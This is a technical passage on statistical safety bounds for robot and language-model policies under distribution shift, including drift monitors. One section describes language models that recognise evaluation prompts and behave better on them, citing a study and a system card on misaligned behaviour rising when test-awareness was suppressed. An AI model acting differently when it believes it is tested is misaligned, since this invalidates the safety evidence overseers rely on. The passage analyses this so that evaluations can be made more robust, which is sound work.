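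In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared four margins:

| Method | Final margin | Runs whose model error stayed within the margin | Runs without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No margin | 0 | Not stated | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated without the extra term | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with the extra term | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

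Only the method with the extra term reached the 90 per cent target, and its margin was just 2 per cent larger than the next largest. All three margins prevented collisions, so in this maze the correction was needed to make the certificate valid but not to avoid collisions.

### Where the shift constant comes from

This approach depends on β or κ. The 2025 paper gives a formula for β based on how a small difference changes over the episode. If each step can enlarge the difference by a factor above 1, β grows exponentially with the horizon, much as c^T does.

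The constant for the simulated pedestrian can be calculated from the published equations. If the car and the pedestrian stay at least 0.8 metres apart, one step can enlarge a sideways difference by up to 7.6 per cent, and the formula gives a β of about 190 over the 50 steps of an episode. Changing the car's speed by 0.01 metres per second would then add 1.9 metres to the radius, more than twice the radius at which the simulation settled. At shorter distances, the pedestrian's reaction becomes so abrupt that no finite constant exists. Real pedestrians may react abruptly at any distance, since a slightly slower car can make someone decide to cross in front of it instead of waiting.

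Both papers say that the formula can be far too cautious and suggest estimating the constant from data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compare the plans and the resulting movements at a grid of radii and take the steepest change. If this estimate is too low with probability at most δ′, the total chance of error is at most δ + δ′. But this method requires first running the policies on the grid, including ones without a certificate. The steepest change between tested radii can also be smaller than the steepest change overall, so the estimate needs the further assumption that no sharp change occurs between grid points.

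The follow-up lists κ among its experimental settings, as 0.8 for a pendulum, 0.3 for the maze and 0.6 for a drone. The certificates are valid if the true values are no larger than these. A simulator is a sensible place to check this if it reproduces the reactions that matter.

### A changed environment

Theorem 4 of Cloete and colleagues also covers changes in the environment and the starting conditions. It requires, for every state, action and next state,

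p_new(s′|s, a) π_new(a|s) ≤ cₜ × p_base(s′|s, a) π_base(a|s),

and a starting distribution with μ_new ≤ c₀ × μ_base. The new violation probability is then at most ε × c₀ × c₁ × … × c_T.

Suppose the new policy makes no action more than 5 per cent more likely, the new environment makes no transition more than 2 per cent more likely, and rush-hour starts become three times as common. Over 21 steps, their base bound of 0.009 rises to 0.009 × 3 × (1.05 × 1.02)^21, or about 0.11. The factor for starting conditions applies once, while the other two compound at every step.

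The developer can enforce the 5 per cent because the policy is their own program, but they can't enforce the 2 per cent, or even calculate it without a model of the environment. If the lorries now reverse faster, they can reach positions that were impossible before, so the ratio is infinite.

Distributionally robust methods replace the cap with a ball, which contains all trajectory distributions within some distance ρ of the recorded one. The bound is the largest violation probability of any distribution in the ball. For KL divergence, inverting the two-outcome inequality gives the answer. With a certified ε of 0.003, the bounds are:

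| Assumed radius, in nats | Bound on the violation probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.0058 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.27 |

All four rows use the same recordings. The bound in the bottom row is almost fifty times as high as the one in the top row only because the developer assumes a larger change.

The Wasserstein distance also works where the old and new distributions don't overlap. It pairs the trajectories of the two distributions as favourably as possible and measures how far apart the pairs are on average. Suppose the average distance is at most ρ, and choose any distance d. A new trajectory can violate only if its partner came within d of a violation or the two lie more than d apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability of the latter is at most ρ/d. So

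v_new ≤ P_base(within d of a violation) + ρ/d.

If 1,000 recorded runs all stayed at least half a metre from a violation and the change moves trajectories by a centimetre on average, the bound is 0.003 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.023. The displacement bound for the pedestrian is a stricter version in which every pair of trajectories lies within βD, so the term ρ/d (0.01/0.5 in this example) disappears.

The recordings from the old environment contain no information about ρ, and samples from the new one can also fail to reveal it. If the new environment produces a previously impossible situation once in 1,000 episodes, the KL divergence is infinite, yet a sample of 1,000 episodes may well not include that situation. A developer who has many complete runs from the new environment can usually do better by using them to certify the policy again. In their review of earlier work, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues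 similarly object that methods based on such balls require exact knowledge of the ball.

Physical knowledge can justify a radius, for instance a limit on how hard the wind can push a drone. Without it, the developer can instead calculate the largest change that keeps the bound acceptable. A bound that starts at 0.003, for example, stays below 0.05 for any change of up to 0.095 nats. The developer still has to judge whether the actual change in the environment is that small.

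### Prompts that a model recognises as a test

Users write different prompts from testers, which changes a language model's starting conditions. The difference matters more if the model can distinguish the two (evaluation awareness) and behaves better on prompts it classifies as tests.

Suppose a model correctly identifies 90 per cent of test prompts as tests and never violates on those, but violates on 2 per cent of the prompts it believes are real. In a test of 1,000 prompts it will produce about two violations, which gives a bound of 0.0063 at δ = 0.05. In actual use, it mistakes only 10 per cent of prompts for tests, so its violation rate is 0.018. The bound fails because the test prompts came from a different distribution than the prompts in actual use, even though the sampling was random and the policy didn't change.

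A tester who knew which prompts the model took for real could give those a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and recover the correct rate. The model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but it can also suspect one without writing so. No one knows how likely a given user's prompt would have been in the tester's collection, either.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets into tests and real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked a random test item above a random real one 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human baseline. If this score is A, the total variation distance between test and real items is at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), which here is about 0.42. For prompts like these, the bound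 q ≤ p + TV could never fall below 0.42, even if the test found no violations. Reweighting would also work less well, because inputs that are easy to tell apart get extreme weights.

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same either way. But in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested increased misaligned behaviour in some tests. Such experiments show that recognition can affect behaviour, but they don't measure the violation rate in actual use, since the suppression may also change other things.

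The most direct remedy is to draw test prompts from real conversations, which brings the two input distributions closer together. This is harder for agents, because the tester also has to replace the real email accounts and servers with convincing copies.

### Noticing that a bound no longer applies

A developer who can't rule out a change can watch for one. *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and Majumdar, 2021) starts from a policy with a PAC-Bayesian bound on its average cost. If the robot does worse than the bound in new environments, that is evidence that the environments have changed. The method limits the rate of false alarms by calculating how likely such a poor result would be without a change. In tests with a grasping arm and a drone, a handful of trials was often enough, because the changes affected performance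 strongly. The method does not respond to changes that leave performance intact, such as a repainted yard.

Suppose the violation bound is 0.003. If it still holds, the binomial formula gives a probability of at most 3.7 per cent for two or more violations in the first 100 deliveries. A tester who accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm would therefore raise an alarm after seeing two or more violations. The tester must fix the number of deliveries in advance.

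Conformal martingales can check for a change after every run. Each new run gets a score, such as the smallest distance to a lorry, and the monitor ranks it among the earlier scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor starts with one unit of play money and bets that the ranks are not equally likely, at odds that are fair if they are. It raises an alarm if its money reaches 20 units. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however many runs it checks.

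A plain conformal martingale would also react to harmless changes in the inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds weights, so that the monitor adapts to mild shifts in the inputs but still raises an alarm for harmful ones. The monitor also helps to diagnose whether the inputs have moved beyond the recorded range or their relation to the outcomes has changed.

No monitor can be quick about rare events. Suppose a monitor bets only on whether each episode contains a violation, and even knows the new rate in advance. With a certified rate of 0.003 and an alarm at 20 units, the delays are roughly:

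| New violation rate | Episodes before the alarm | Violations by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.006 | 2,900 | 17 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 3 or 4 | 1 |

A score such as the distance to the nearest lorry can give an earlier warning if the robot starts driving closer before it commits any violations. The score doesn't help with the loading ramp, where every trip before the fatal one looks normal. A monitor that ranks each run among all earlier ones can also miss a slow drift, because the changed runs gradually become part of the comparison.

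Both kinds of monitor need a person or a sensor to score each episode correctly. For a robot, a distance sensor may be enough. If a language model leaks information without anyone noticing, the violations are not counted and the alarm does not go off.
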